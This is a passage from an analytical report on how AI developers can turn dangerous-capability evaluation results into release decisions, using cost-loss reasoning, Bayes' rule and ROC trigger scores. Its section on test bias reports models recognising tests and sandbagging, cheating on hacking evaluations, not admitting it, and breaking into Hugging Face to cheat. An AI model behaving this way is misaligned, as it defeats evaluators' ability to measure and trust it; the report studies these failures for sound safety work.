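A developer that considered only its own interests would never gain by holding the release, because the hold would cost it as much as it saved even if the capability were certain to be present. For society, the hold is worthwhile if the probability that the capability is present is above 5 percent. At any probability between 5 and 100 percent, the developer and someone weighing society's interests could agree about the test results and still disagree about whether to hold the release.

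The cost of the precaution, C, can also be higher or lower for society than for the developer. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, the developer loses revenue but society may lose very little. But the developer may also ignore much of the cost to blocked users and unprotected defenders.

A developer also tends to bear a smaller share of the loss as the disaster grows. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the owners of a $1 trillion company could bear at most a tenth of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. That is unsurprising in a document meant for investors, but it illustrates how a company can describe its own potential losses at length without estimating the public's.

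Abaluck concludes that outside regulation is necessary because companies do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. He proposes that regulators use forecasts of disaster as a tripwire for intervention, and describes accurate forecasts as a key input to a cost-benefit test. Ideally, regulators would also forecast how much each possible intervention would reduce the risk. That reduction corresponds to eL, the part of the loss that a precaution prevents, which cannot be calculated from a forecast of disaster alone.

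Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse the same gap mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. It learns more by scaling up and by waiting, but it can never scale back down. Society's payoff, v, rises with the scale of a good technology and falls with the scale of a bad one. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function and g(0) = 0. Because g is convex, its slope never falls as v rises, so the firm is at least as willing to gamble as society is. The developer in the worked example would fit this model if it kept all the gains but bore only 5 percent of the losses, so that g(v) is v for gains and 0.05v for losses.

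Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can handle such a firm with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The cap stops the firm from going too fast but lets it go slower, which it may choose to do if it has better information than the regulator. Society also gains from that caution, because the firm must have decided the risk wasn't worth taking even though it bears less of the harm than society does.

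The regulator therefore does not need to know what the firm knows or what share of the loss the firm bears. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to change later. In an extension of the model, people can develop protections while they wait, which gives society another reason to go slowly.

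The model has only one firm, so it does not capture a rival abroad that ignores the cap. The regulator also has to know how society values the technology's benefits and harms, so it still needs estimates much like C and L. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

Legal liability could narrow the gap by making the firm pay for harm to others. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the same two economists consider a firm that pays for the harm it would otherwise ignore, up to a maximum. Beyond that maximum, the firm again bears too little of the loss. In their example, the best policy still includes a hard limit on development.

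### Which estimate matters most

With every component included, the probability at which a decision-maker should act is:

C / (e × s × q × H)

Here q is the chance of a disaster if the capability is present, H is the harm the disaster would do, and s is the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears or chooses to count. In the table, one input changes at a time while the others keep their values from the worked example. The ranges are illustrative.

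| Input | Value in the example | Range | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if the capability is present (q) | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 50% to 0.5% |
| Harm from the disaster (H) | $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion to $5 trillion | 25% to 1% |
| Cost of the precaution (C) | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion to $2 billion | 1% to 20% |
| Share of the loss counted (s) | 100% | 5% to 100% | 100% to 5% |
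| Share of the loss removed (e) | 100% | 20% to 100% | 25% to 5% |

Uncertainty about the chance of disaster, q, moves the threshold most, by a factor of 100. Doubling any input either doubles or halves the threshold, so q matters most only because it is the hardest to estimate. A developer can estimate the cost of a delay from its sales and test its filters against simulated attacks, but it has no record of similar disasters from which to estimate q.

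Unlike the other inputs, the share of the loss to count is not something more research would settle. A developer that counts only its own losses and a government that counts everyone's can accept the same evidence and still be 95 percentage points apart.

Small errors matter when the probability of danger is close to the threshold. In the worked example, the expected benefit of a hold is twice its cost at a probability of 10 percent. If the true cost were more than twice the estimate, or the chance of disaster less than half the estimate, the developer should release the model. Errors can also combine to raise the threshold, which would be 20 percent if the cost were twice as high and the precaution removed only half the loss.

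This leaves a developer plenty of room to choose figures that support the decision it already prefers. It can limit the temptation by writing down its estimates of C and L before it sees the test result, since neither depends on that result.

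## Turning a test result into a probability

The cost-loss rule requires p, the probability that the capability is present, but an evaluation produces a score, or an alarm if the score is high enough. A developer can use Bayes' rule to convert that result into a probability, given the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

### Bayes' rule

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A base rate of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. Bayes' rule is then:

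odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer in the worked example puts the base rate at 10 percent and uses a test with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

- After an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31 percent.
- After an all-clear, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 1/4. The odds fall to 1 to 36, which is a probability of 2.7 percent.

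The imagined 1,000 models give the same answers, because 80 of the 260 alarms were hits and 20 of the 740 all-clears were misses.

The six-week hold was worthwhile if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 5 percent. The developer should therefore hold the model after an alarm, even though it is probably harmless, and release it after an all-clear.

The same test result can justify opposite decisions if the base rates differ.

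| Base rate | After an alarm | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

A base rate of 1 percent keeps the probability below the 5 percent threshold even after an alarm, and a base rate of 20 percent keeps it above the threshold even after an all-clear.

A developer with several test results can multiply their likelihood ratios, but only if the tests make their errors independently. Two independent alarms would have a combined ratio of 16 and raise the probability from 10 to 64 percent. Two benchmarks with similar questions tend to be wrong about the same models, so the second alarm adds much less, and it would add nothing if the two tests always agreed.

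Treating every result as an alarm or an all-clear also discards information, because a score far above the cut-off is usually stronger evidence than one just above it. With enough reference models, a developer could estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each range of scores.

### Where the base rate comes from

Without a list of which past models were dangerous, developers have to estimate the base rate from earlier models, capability trends or expert forecasts.

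Earlier models are the most direct guide. If the last model fell well short of the capability threshold and the new one is only a little better, the base rate should be low. But even two versions of the same model can differ a good deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against company networks. The newer version completed an attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

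Extrapolating from trends can account for such improvement, but the trends can change quickly. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models then did substantially better than either estimate implied.

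Suppose a capability threshold corresponds to tasks four times as long as those today's best model can complete. Models would reach it in 16 months at the slower rate and in just over 9 months at the faster rate. A developer planning a release in a year would choose a low base rate using the 16-month estimate and a high one using the 9-month estimate. The measurements are also least certain for long tasks, which matter most here. AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

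Expert forecasts can draw on more kinds of evidence, but experts have made large errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most respondents thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

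Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but 5 percent did. Virologists predicted 40 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, predicted 16 percent. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to take the base rate from subject specialists alone.

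Some published forecasts estimate harm, though they look like base rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into six factors, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try. Righetti estimates that AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack would raise the annual risk from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher figure.

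These estimates assume that the capability is present, so they belong in L. A developer that used them as the base rate would confuse the chance of an epidemic with the chance that its model has the capability.

The base rate also has to exclude the result of the test itself. If the developer raises its base rate because of a high score and then multiplies by the likelihood ratio for that score, it counts the same evidence twice. The developer can avoid this by writing down the base rate before the test.

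### How much a clean test proves

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how far a clean result should lower the probability of danger. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how often a dangerous model would produce harmful output during the test.

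Suppose evaluators send a model n prompts and see no harmful output. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output at a rate h, with an acceptable model, which does so at half that rate. The unsafe model passes every prompt with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, and the acceptable one with probability (1 − h/2)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore:

[(1 − h) / (1 − h/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If h is 1 in 1,000, an unsafe model would pass them all 59 percent of the time and an acceptable one 77 percent of the time. A clean pass is then weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.77. In the worked example, it would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 10 to 7.9 percent, and the developer should still hold the model. If h is 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, the probability falls to 0.8 percent, and the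 developer should release the model.

The formula can also show how many prompts a test needs. Let R be how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, and let O be the odds of danger before the test. Release becomes the better choice when the odds fall to 1/R, so the clean result needs a likelihood ratio of 1/(R × O) or less. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(R × O) / ln[(1 − h/2) / (1 − h)] ≈ 2 ln(R × O) / h

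Kaur applies this to the hypothetical regulator who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts from even odds, R × O is 100.

| Rate of harmful output from an unsafe model | Prompts needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The test has to be about ten times as long when harmful output is ten times as rare. The largest of the eight public test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row.

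The worked example needs less evidence because the developer starts from odds of 1 to 9 and considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A clean test would need 149 prompts if h were 1 in 100, but still about 15,000 if h were 1 in 10,000.

These numbers also depend on what the evaluators want to tell apart. If an acceptable model never produced harmful output, the regulator would need about half as many prompts (459 in the first row and 46,000 in the last), but the conclusion about rare harms would be the same.

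Kaur still considers benchmarks informative when harmful output is common in unsafe models. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on 1 in 100 prompts, it should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, compared with two or three for an acceptable model. Finding only one would then be evidence that the model is acceptable, although finding none would be stronger evidence.

That comparison concerns the rate of harmful output. One reproducible success may be enough to establish that a model can do something at all, but thousands of failures may still leave open whether it can.

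All these figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial. Test writers often produce many variations of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. If 915 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as 269 independent prompts.

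The prompts also have to resemble what attackers would ask, because a clean result puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful output only for the kinds of request in the test.

### Why a more discriminating test beats a longer one

The long benchmark is weak because unsafe and acceptable models respond to most of its prompts in the same way. A test that separates them better can provide as much evidence with far fewer trials.

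Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, or 1/9. When h is 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. Three failed campaigns would have a combined ratio of 1/729, more than enough for the regulator who needed 9,204 clean prompts.

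A test with a high hit rate may still discriminate poorly. Suppose another red team also succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models, but against 85 percent of acceptable ones as well. A failure by this team has a likelihood ratio of 10/15, or two-thirds. Five failures have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Developers that report only a red team's success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out its success rate against acceptable ones, which readers also need to interpret the result.

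These comparisons assume that the campaigns are independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one campaign, not a hundred trials. A second campaign counts separately only if it starts from scratch, for example with another expert who knows nothing about the first attempt.

Evaluators can measure a test's hit rate by running it on models they know have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests flag them. The false alarm rate is harder to measure because evaluators need models they know are acceptable.

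### What biases the result

Bayes' rule gives the wrong probability if the test's real error rates differ from the ones in the calculation. The examples below all use a base rate of 10 percent.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | After an alarm | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as designed | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Weak elicitation halves both rates | 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |
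| Dangerous models hide half of the expected hits | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Leaked questions raise scores | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

A developer that wrongly believed its test worked as designed would release the model after an all-clear in the second and third cases, even though the true probability was above the 5 percent threshold. Leaked questions would make the developer overestimate the danger after an alarm, but holding the model back would still be right. In this example, only the biases that make models look weaker lead to a wrong decision.

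**Weak elicitation.** A model may fail a task because evaluators gave it poor tools or stopped it too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how results change when models can process more tokens (small pieces of text). Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete from about 2 hours to 14 hours. In one simulated network attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. More tokens do not always help, as scores on a set of health questions levelled off within the usual token limits.

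As *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues, a developer's result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders may have better tools or spend more. One useful check is to raise the spending limit until the score stops improving.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

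That experiment measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. But *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. Awareness of a test can therefore affect at least some safety results.

Running more prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide its ability on every prompt. A clean result then has at least a 10 percent probability even if the model is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.1. After a million clean prompts, the regulator who started from even odds would still put the probability that the model is dangerous at 9 percent or more, far above the 1 percent maximum for release.

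Testing reference models may not reveal the problem either. If a reference model performs at its full ability and the new model does not, the hit rate measured on the reference model will be too high for the new one.

**Leaked questions and cheating.** Models can inflate their scores by recalling leaked questions from training or by finding the answers during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards. AISI checks transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results.

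An alarm can be correct even when a model cheated on the test. CSIS describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and obtained information that helped them cheat on a hacking evaluation. Their score was worthless, but the break-in was itself strong evidence of hacking ability.

A flawed test is also not evidence that a model is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that gaps in evaluations create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists. If a test is so poor that dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to pass, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the model is dangerous stays at the base rate.

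### What "no significant difference" means

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how to interpret a reassuring result from an experiment with people. Other tests had given reason for concern. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Hong's team tested whether such help carried over to laboratory work.

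The researchers randomly chose which of the 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, could use models. The novices worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged their results did not know which group each novice was in. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many novices completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

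Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The results are compatible with models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between.

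The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong's team did not calculate p for a dangerous capability, but we can calculate it from these figures. Suppose a dangerous model is one that doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. The trial would miss such a model 64 percent of the time. If a model that makes no difference gets a non-significant result 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 64/95, or 0.67. From a base rate of 10 percent, p falls only to 7 percent, still high enough to justify the hold in the worked example. If a dangerous model is instead one that triples the odds, the trial would miss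 it 27 percent of the time. The ratio is then 27/95 and p falls to 3.1 percent, low enough for release.

The numbers are more informative than the phrase "no significant difference". Nine people succeeded, and four of them were in the group with models. The chance of exactly that split is 25 percent if models made no difference, about 11 percent if they doubled the odds of success, and about 4 percent if they tripled them.

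| What the developer uses | Probability that models double the odds | Probability that models triple the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% |
| "No significant difference" | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Four successes against five | 4.4% | 1.8% |

Each column compares one possible effect with no effect. For a doubling, the exact numbers bring the probability just below the 5 percent threshold, while the phrase alone leaves it above. A small change in the base rate would reverse that.

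Other results from the same trial suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86 percent probability that models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, and how reassuring it is depends on how much help a developer considers dangerous.

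The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They were forecasting harm rather than p, but most evidently did not treat the trial as proof of safety.

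The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, where a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Better advice may not be enough for a novice to succeed in the laboratory, but a developer with a 2026 model cannot assume that the trial would have the same result today.

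## Choosing the trigger score and how many false alarms to accept

The imagined test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, but those rates depend on the trigger score, the lowest score that counts as an alarm. Some developers set this score in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy with an "alert threshold" for its early warning tests, used to flag models that may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of testing.

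A lower trigger score catches more of the dangerous models, but it also holds back more of the harmless ones. The best score depends on the base rate and the cost-loss ratio as well as on the test.

### The ROC curve

Suppose the scores of harmless models follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the scores of dangerous models follow another of the same width but with a higher average. Because the two curves overlap, some harmless models will score above the trigger and some dangerous ones below it, wherever the developer sets it. Lowering the trigger always increases both hits (dangerous models that score above it) and false alarms (harmless models that do).

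A graph can show every possible trigger as a point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Together the points form the ROC (relative, or receiver, operating characteristic) curve. The curve comes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell apart two things that are easily confused. Psychologists use the theory widely, and meteorologists have adopted it.

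The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the trigger is so high that no model reaches it. As the developer lowers the trigger, the curve climbs steeply, because very high scores are much more common among dangerous models. It then flattens towards the top right corner, where every model sets off the alarm. The curve for a perfect test would reach the top left corner, where the test catches every dangerous model without any false alarms, while the curve for a useless test would follow the diagonal, because the test would flag dangerous and harmless models at the same rate.

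The further apart the two bell curves are, the closer the ROC curve comes to the top left corner. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI's work, gives the usual formula for the distance:

separation = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. A hit rate of 80 percent becomes 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 20 percent becomes −0.84, so the average scores of dangerous and harmless models in the imagined test are 1.68 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a randomly chosen dangerous model would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 88 percent of the time.

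The formula fails when a developer has few reference models. If the test flags all five dangerous reference models, the hit rate is 100 percent and the separation is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of models, which changes the hit rate from 5 out of 5 to 5.5 out of 6, or 92 percent.

Changing the trigger score changes the balance between false alarms and missed dangers, but it does not make the test more accurate. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, treat greater accuracy and a more useful balance of errors as separate improvements that require different methods. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the related point that relabelling or rescoring a test's raw results cannot raise the limit on what the test can reveal about a model's safety.

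American tornado warnings are an example of moving along the curve. After 2011, the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell, and so did the false alarm ratio. Brooks and Correia found that forecasters' ability to tell tornadoes from other storms had hardly changed. They concluded that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, apparently in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of 2011. Forecasters faced no such pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, which showed little or no change.

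Brooks and Correia calculate that, at the service's level of skill, each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio lowers the detection rate by about two points. Detection declined most for weak tornadoes, which limits the harm. But Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of how much harm missed tornadoes and false alarms each cause, and without one nobody can say whether the stricter standard was better. Their analysis also requires a count of the storms for which forecasters rightly issued no warning. Nobody keeps that count, so they assumed that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado.

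### Finding the best trigger

The cost-loss rule already contains the answer. Let s be the base rate and a the cost-loss ratio, C/L. A precaution pays when the odds of danger are above a/(1 − a), and Bayes' rule gives those odds as s/(1 − s) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. The developer should therefore act when:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − s)/s] × [a/(1 − a)]

Stephenson derives the same condition from total expenses. Suppose a developer lowers the trigger slightly. The hit rate rises by a small amount, ΔH, and the false alarm rate by ΔF. Each extra hit saves L − C, and each extra false alarm costs C. Per model tested, the change saves s × ΔH × (L − C) and costs (1 − s) × ΔF × C. Lowering the trigger is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger, so the best trigger is where the two are equal:

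ΔH/ΔF = [(1 − s)/s] × [C/(L − C)]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the trigger. The right side is the same as before, because C/(L − C) equals a/(1 − a). The condition also holds outside weather forecasting. A National Academies appendix on test cut-offs derives it for any test where each kind of error carries a burden, and *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) uses it for alarms that assist human operators.

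In the worked example, s is 10 percent and a is 5 percent, so the developer should hold a model if its score has a likelihood ratio above 9 × 1/19, or 0.47. This includes some models whose scores are evidence of safety. A score with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 is twice as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, but it lowers the probability of danger only from 10 to 5.3 percent, which is still above the 5 percent threshold.

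To turn the ratio into a score, let x be a model's score in standard deviations above the average for harmless models. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.68 standard deviations apart, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(1.68 × (x − 0.84)). The ratio is 1 at x = 0.84, midway between the averages, and 0.47 at x ≈ 0.40. The table shows the results for several trigger scores, including the cost of the holds and the expected loss from misses.

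| Trigger score (x) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are false | Expected expense per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 51% | 5% | 47% | $0.53 billion |
| 0.84 (midpoint) | 80% | 20% | 69% | $0.33 billion |
| 0.40 (best) | 90% | 35% | 78% | $0.30 billion |
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 83% | $0.32 billion |
| Hold every model | 100% | 100% | 90% | $0.50 billion |
| Release every model | 0% | 0% | – | $1.00 billion |

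With the trigger at the midpoint, the developer holds 26 percent of models, at an average cost of $0.13 billion per model tested. It misses a dangerous model 2 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $0.20 billion. The best trigger raises the average cost of holding models to $0.20 billion and halves the expected loss from misses to $0.10 billion.

The cost changes slowly near the best trigger score. A developer that set the trigger at 0 instead of 0.40 would lose only about $0.02 billion per model, so it does not need to know the exact shape of the curves.

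### How many false alarms are worth one true one

Across 1,000 models, moving from the midpoint to the best trigger adds 10 hits and 132 false alarms. The 142 extra holds cost $71 billion and prevent an expected loss of about $100 billion. The developer's expected net saving is therefore about $29 billion, even though 13 of every 14 extra holds are unnecessary.

Among the models that set off the alarm, those that score closest to the trigger are the least likely to be dangerous. A model that scores exactly at the best trigger has a 5 percent probability of having the capability, so among 20 such models, on average one would be dangerous and 19 harmless. Holding all 20 costs $10 billion, which equals the expected loss from releasing the dangerous one. At the margin, the developer should therefore accept up to 19 false alarms for each true alarm.

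That limit applies only to models that score right at the trigger. Overall, the best trigger produces about three and a half false alarms for each true one, because most flagged models score well above it. A developer that kept lowering the trigger until 19 of every 20 alarms overall were false would go far too low. In this example it would end up holding every model, since even that produces only nine false alarms for each true one.

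The best trigger score also depends on the base rate of dangerous models. If 1 percent of models were dangerous, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 5.2 to trigger precautions, and the best trigger would flag 44 percent of dangerous models and 3 percent of harmless ones. If half were dangerous, it would flag more than 99 percent of dangerous models and 82 percent of harmless ones.

The best trigger score falls as the potential loss rises. With a base rate of 10 percent and a loss of $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the best trigger score would flag 84 percent of harmless models. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI systems with deliberate gaps in their abilities, calls such a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

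All these triggers minimise the average expense, so someone who mainly fears a ruinous run of losses should accept more false alarms. Stephenson simulates months of daily forecasts for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The average monthly expense is lowest at a false alarm rate of 8 percent, but the expense in a very bad month is lowest at 23 percent.

### Why a 5 percent significance level is the wrong standard

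Scientists usually call a result significant if it would occur at most 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. A developer that follows this convention, and assumes a model is harmless until a test shows otherwise, accepts a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

In the worked example, that standard would put the trigger at 1.64. The test would miss almost half of the dangerous models, and the expected cost would be $0.53 billion, more than the cost of holding every model without testing any.

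The convention doesn't depend on how bad a false alarm or a miss would be. With a base rate of 10 percent, a 5 percent false alarm rate would be right only if the cost-loss ratio were about 0.30, which makes a miss little more than twice as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put the harm of releasing a dangerous model that low.

The convention also doesn't account for the base rate. With the stakes in the worked example, a 5 percent false alarm rate would be right if only about 1.3 percent of models were dangerous. Many philosophers argue that the evidence scientists demand should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to show that setting this standard also requires considering the base rate.

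A developer that wanted a simple convention would do better to reverse the burden of proof and limit misses to 5 percent. In this example, the expected expense would be about $0.32 billion, which is close to the minimum. That closeness is a coincidence of the stakes assumed here, and a cheaper disaster or a more expensive hold would change it.

### The boy who cried wolf

A policy under which 78 percent of alarms are false may be correct in theory but still fail if people stop responding to the alarms. Executives may start to ignore evaluators, and regulators or the public may start to ignore the company.

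Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the cost-loss rule to this problem. They estimate that it costs $60 for six villagers to spend an hour looking for a wolf, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance of one, even though up to 90 percent of his warnings could then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming when about 67 percent of his warnings had been false, which on these figures was a mistake because the boy's standard was reasonable.

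Real people may behave like the villagers, so Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, q, the probability that people act on a warning. If the forecast probability of the event is p, the expected expense after a warning is:

qC + (1 − q)pL

If q is constant, it is still best to warn when p exceeds C/L. If people ignore half of all warnings regardless of how many are false, each warning has half the benefit but also half the cost. The best threshold changes only if false alarms reduce q.

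Roulston and Smith first assume, for simplicity, that q equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn. One person in ten responds if forecasters warn at 10 percent, and everybody responds if they warn only when certain. They also assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common. Under these assumptions, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 percent, when the precaution costs little compared with the loss. For the worked example's cost-loss ratio of 0.05, the best threshold is also 58 percent, instead of 5 percent.

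That result follows from an extreme assumption about how quickly people lose patience with false alarms. In one case where people are more tolerant and the cost-loss ratio is 0.01, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold is about 30 percent, which cuts the expected expense by more than half compared with warning at 1 percent.

Allowing for people's intolerance of false alarms helps much less when events are rare and people are very intolerant. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give, so the saving falls below 5 percent. Britain's severe weather service issued its early warnings at a probability of 60 percent. Intolerance might explain that high threshold, but on this model the public would have to be so intolerant that the threshold saved little. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the relationship between false alarms and compliance, on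 which the rest of the model depends, is "poorly understood".

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Some of the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualties. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But the study did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

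Many forecasters found the effect easy to believe after 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the forecaster James Spann, who was certain that false alarms had caused deaths in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 percent of warnings were false.

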